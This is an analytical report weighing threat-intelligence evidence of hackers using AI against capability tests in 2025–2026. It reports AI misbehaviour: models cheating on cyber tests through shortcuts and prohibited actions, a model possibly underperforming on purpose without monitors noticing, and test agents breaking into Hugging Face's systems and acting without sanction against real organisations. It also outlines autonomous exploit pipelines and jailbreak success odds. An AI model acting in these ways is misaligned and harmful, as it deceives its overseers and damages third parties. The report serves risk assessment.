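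More disclosures can also lead to more exploitation when attackers use no AI. If hackers exploit a fixed share of public flaws, twice as many flaws will give them twice as many exploits. GTIG's main example fits this account. A research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of hackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. The agent belonged to people looking for flaws to fix, and The Record does not mention the six groups using AI. Better detection could also raise the number of flaws recorded as exploited, because exploitation is counted only once somebody notices it.

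The statistics are therefore good evidence that AI is adding to the number of known flaws, but they only suggest that it helps attackers. GTIG called confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend, and said that public data undercounts the flaws AI has found.

### exploit_agent

Less than seven weeks later, GTIG reported a direct example of the method it had called possible. *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published on 16 November, described a system that GTIG's researchers named exploit_agent. They found it on an exposed staging server, where the hackers kept their tools and victims' data.

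In the system Otto describes, several AI agents watch widely used software for new patches. The agents run on a mix of leading commercial models and models on the hackers' own machines. When a patch appears, the system compares the code before and after, infers what the flaw was, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server. One script deleted the webshells of rival hackers.

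GTIG concluded that hackers had for the first time used such tools to find and exploit flaws automatically from start to finish, "without a human in the loop". People still built the system and supplied its access to AI models, and a configuration file had instructions in Russian showing where to enter the access keys. The sequence from a new patch to an attack ran unattended. This is a real change from the campaign Anthropic had reported a year earlier, in which an operator approved the main steps. But exploit_agent finds flaws through published patches, so it exploits n-days, and GTIG's September statement about zero-day systems could still hold.

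The researchers had direct access to the tools and the victim data, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. They inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but named no group or government. Otto doesn't report how many break-ins succeeded or what share of attacks worked, so the case establishes that unattended attacks happen but not that they are more productive than attacks with an operator.

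GTIG also reported that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving conspicuous traces for investigators. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and GTIG thought they were probably AI-generated. However, a high failure rate matters less when attempts take little effort.

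### ARTEX and the evidence from outside Google

Other organisations reported automated attacks that autumn, many of them involving ARTEX, a software framework for running AI agents. Its developer released it publicly in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after hackers abused it, but copies still circulate.

The FBI issued an alert on 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. It also linked the tool to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. This is much stronger evidence of harm than GTIG had for the May exploit.

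Some of the alert's other numbers are weaker evidence. Researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but these are installations, not attacks, and some may belong to legitimate testers. The FBI first wrote that a compromise of customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version six days later that said "attempted sign-ins" instead. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so the original figure is not a reliable count of break-ins.

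The FBI also relied partly on research by security companies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, traces the count of control panels to Censys. Greig reports that Microsoft separately attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, and that Amazon saw groups linked to China steal access keys for AI models and use them to pay for the search for more keys. Greig also connects ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions, which caused a national scandal in Japan, but gives no figures for the attacks.

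On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figures. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The NCSC still called the result "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run. The two statements are compatible because a productivity gain is also a form of uplift.

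A case from the security company CrowdStrike gives more direct evidence of how much skill an attacker needs. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without specifying which services to examine or how to explore them. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the site handled database requests. The attacker may have known how to do this by hand, but didn't have to explain it to the agent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that users must know what to ask applies poorly to an agent that needs only a target.

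These organisations could see attacks that never involved Gemini, so their combined evidence considerably weakens the complaint that Google sees only some of the attacks. They are not fully independent, because they cite one another and often examined the same tool. Publicity about ARTEX may also have led victims to attribute attacks to AI that they would once have attributed to an ordinary scanner. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) notes that no evidence tied ARTEX to that month's outages at Microsoft, American banks and elsewhere, although the FBI issued its alert during them.

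### The findings in argument

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (November 2026) also promotes AI Threat Defense, a security service that runs on Gemini. The evidence supports the claim that autonomous attacks have happened. The word "era" in the title implies that they are common, and the FBI and NCSC reports support that better than one exposed server does.

Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* cites exploit_agent as a reason for organisations to fix flaws faster. Speed matters because exploit_agent studies patches to work out where to attack people who have not installed them.

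British officials made a similar case from their own evidence. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because hackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. The agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. Google's Kent Walker had written in January 2025 that defenders were still ahead.

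Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the longer run. Johnson reports that Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires. The comparison holds if organisations fix old weaknesses faster than new ones appear. Many organisations will struggle to do so, because disclosures have doubled in eight months and hackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days.

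Much of the hacking relied on older or cheaper models, which complicates the dispute over frontier models. exploit_agent drew partly on leading commercial models, but the FBI found that the ARTEX systems attackers controlled mostly used cheap Chinese models. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said many hackers use older models whose "safeguards are easy to overcome". Good evidence that AI helps attackers therefore does not always show that the newest models do, and restricting only those models would have left much of the autumn's hacking unaffected.

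## How the reports compare with capability tests

AI laboratories and government institutes can test a model before hackers misuse it. They set it hacking tasks and count how many it completes, which they call a capability evaluation. Through 2025 and the first months of 2026, the results of these tests looked more alarming than GTIG's reports. Google runs these tests as well as reporting on misuse, and in one early project its researchers used GTIG's records to decide what to test.

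### From misuse records to test tasks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could let attackers carry out the most resource-intensive parts of an attack with few resources. The researchers therefore set out to identify those parts and test AI models on them.

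The paper starts from more than 12,000 cases in GTIG's records. Its abstract describes these as AI involvement in "cyber incidents", but the main text and a summary by Google DeepMind (2025) describe them as attempts to use AI in attacks. "Attempts" is probably right, because the paper's examples match the Gemini requests in GTIG's January 2025 report. That report gave no total, and this figure may be the closest thing to one, although a "case" could be one prompt or a long conversation.

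Next, the researchers combined these cases with Mandiant's data on break-ins and a public list of major attacks. They picked seven typical kinds of attack, looking for ones that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting other people's traffic, zero-day attacks, and two attacks on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). The list includes zero-day attacks even though the hackers in GTIG's January report had asked about flaws that were already public, so the tests were not limited to what hackers had tried.

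The researchers then divided attacks into stages, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage. Ten of Google's security experts studied 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the malware or exploit was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged about 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19%. The dollar figures are rough, since the SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

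Finally, they chose 50 tasks that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The tasks came from Pattern Labs, a testing company that had kept them private so models could not learn the answers in training. Each is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. The model could run up to 30 commands per task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%). It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an idea that had failed. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, not breakthrough capabilities. GTIG had reached a similar conclusion from the chat records two months earlier.

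This agreement is somewhat informative, because the model's test scores didn't depend on what the hackers GTIG observed had been doing with it. The framework's last step is to score how much a model cuts the cost of an attack, but the paper's measured results are success rates. A model that solves 40% of the tasks in a stage might save an attacker weeks, or almost no time if a person has to check every answer.

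### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public review of those tests, found that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The revision raises the estimated growth from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded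 the faster trend.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from one machine to the next. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an attack on industrial controls. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show that both models can complete "The Last Ones", but ten attempts are too few to rank them, since equally good models would produce a gap this large in Mythos Preview's favour almost one time in five.

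OpenAI also reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. Earlier models had reached only the lower "High" threshold.

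OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. Either would be a novel capability for most attackers.

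Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by security experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

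The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On simulated multi-stage operations, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular wrote that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

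That fits poorly with a threshold that mentions "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's published examples are one browser and one operating system, from expert-led assessments. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Both sets of tests show that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in widely used software, but there is less public evidence on how many well-protected systems it can break. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls clear thresholds "inherently difficult" to set, partly because a capability that is advanced today may later be common in defence.

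Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Google's own cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied it in November 2025, and Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The report treated the risk largely as a matter of cheaper attacks. Google's models have improved since. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google released to selected defenders in September 2026, surpassed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws on its own. Google said it had prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them, so the result is good evidence of how well Gemini can find flaws but little evidence of how well it can attack.

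Set side by side, the tests and GTIG's reports run like this.

| Period | Capability tests | GTIG's reports |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 11 of 50 tasks | Productivity gains, no novel capabilities |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | AISI shortens its doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months | Malware that calls a model, then "productivity gains" again |
| April to May 2026 | Mythos Preview completes both AISI ranges | A zero-day exploit probably built with AI |
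| September to November 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Credential theft in under six hours, then unattended attacks |

### What each kind of evidence measures

A test score depends on conditions that the tester chooses, and several of them make hacking easier than it is in a real attack. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. According to AISI, they also have no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled. OpenAI's exploit scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, which is less restricted than what ordinary customers get.

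Models also cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI checked used shortcuts or prohibited actions in cyber tests, GPT-5.4 about 14% of the time. If a model finds the hidden text by a route the task's designer didn't intend, the score overstates the skill that the task was supposed to measure. (A shortcut out of a locked test environment may, of course, take some hacking skill of its own.)

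Other conditions make scores too low. The Decoder notes that success on AISI's ranges rose with the amount of text a model could generate while working, so an attacker who lets the model generate more may get better results than the test showed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could also underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing, although this happened in tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors.

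GTIG's evidence comes from real targets with whatever defences they had, and from hackers who had to deal with product safeguards. But it covers only hackers who were detected, and it is published after a delay. GTIG's February 2026 report described the last quarter of 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The hackers it describes could not have used that model, so the "productivity gains" it reports don't contradict AISI's spring results. By May, GTIG was describing "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers.

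Neither kind of evidence measures uplift. Researchers could measure it directly by giving similar people the same target, letting only some of them use a model, and comparing the results, but very few have done this. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2024 Meta study in which volunteers attempted hacking tasks with and without the company's Llama 3 model and did not do significantly better with it. That model is far weaker than the best models available to hackers in 2026. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework to attempt challenges from a national competition. With one student and no comparison group, the study can show what it is like to learn this way, but not how much of the student's progress came from the AI.

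A good uplift study of current agents would need novices and professionals, a realistic network and live defenders. It would be expensive, and agents make it harder to design. When an agent needs only the name of a target, the study barely measures the person, and it would be more useful to compare the agent with an ordinary automated scanner.

Without such studies, reviewers have to piece the two kinds of evidence together. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts wrote for governments early in the year, does this in a table showing, for each kind of attack, whether attacks have increased, the evidence that attackers used AI, and how much AI probably contributed to the increase. Test results elsewhere in the chapter show what the models could have done. The report cites GTIG's publications of January and November 2025, and the table quotes the November one under the theft of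 data and credentials. For this kind of theft, the authors judged AI's contribution limited and "likely secondary to other factors". They found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI, but were uncertain whether it had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

That is a fair reading of what was known at the time, except that the report treats malware that queries an AI model as experimental, although hackers had already used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, in live operations. The report's statement that nobody had reported fully autonomous attacks from start to finish is a more important problem for anyone citing it now, because GTIG reported unattended attacks in November 2026.

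Such reviews can also count the same evidence twice. For example, OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, restates GTIG's September findings without confirming them.

### Why hackers did less than the models could

Part of the gap may not be real, since hackers can misuse AI where neither Google nor anyone else is looking. The three main explanations for the rest are that hackers adopt new tools slowly, that safeguards keep them from the best models, and that tests overstate what models can do to real targets.

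If slow adoption is the reason, hackers should eventually do what models could already do in tests, often with models that are no longer new. Building the software around a model takes time, and a gang that makes good money from stolen passwords has little reason to hurry. This explanation fits 2026 well. Hackers were experimenting with agents in February and running unattended attacks in November, and many of them used older or cheaper models.

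If the safeguards explanation is right, hackers should avoid well-guarded models and use open ones, which they can run without supervision, and misuse should jump whenever open models catch up. In AISI's tests during 2025, open models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since found a smaller gap, although it cautioned that open models might not repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Even perfect safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay hackers by only a few months.

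AI models' safeguards don't always hold. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get round its safety training, and the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, a hacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI also has further filters and can close accounts, so the hacker's real chance is lower.

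The ARTEX attackers' use of cheap Chinese models fits the explanation that safeguards keep attackers from using leading models, but they may have chosen the Chinese models for their price. exploit_agent used leading commercial models, which is evidence against that explanation. Safeguards may still be preventing the worst uses, since GTIG had seen no fully automated zero-day attacks as of September. Such attacks are close to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. But OpenAI released Astra only on 3 September, so slow adoption could also explain why GTIG had seen none.

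The evidence from 2026 counts most against the idea that tests overstate how well AI works in real attacks. That idea predicts that hackers who do adopt the tools will get poor results, and that the gap between tests and attacks will stay open. But hackers using AI agents succeeded in the credential theft that GTIG reported in September and in the ARTEX data thefts in South Korea.

Some of the best evidence that test skills carry over to real systems comes from tests that went wrong. During a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike a test puzzle, those systems were not built to have a solution. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents it was testing had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The Hacker News reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests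 of its unreleased models after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which is also some evidence that safeguards work.

The explanation still holds for well-defended targets, given Irregular's results and the NCSC's confidence in good security practice. But the tests have been informative even for these targets, because they showed a weakness that GTIG also noticed in exploit_agent. On Irregular's smaller tasks, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evading detection, hardly better than its predecessor's 51%.

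Slow adoption therefore best explains why GTIG saw so little in 2025 and so much more a year later. Safeguards probably influenced which models hackers used, and may be holding back automated zero-day attacks. Their effect should become clearer once open models reach Astra's level. If such attacks then jump within weeks, safeguards had been preventing many of them. A slow rise would suggest that the delay came from the time hackers need to build and test their own systems.
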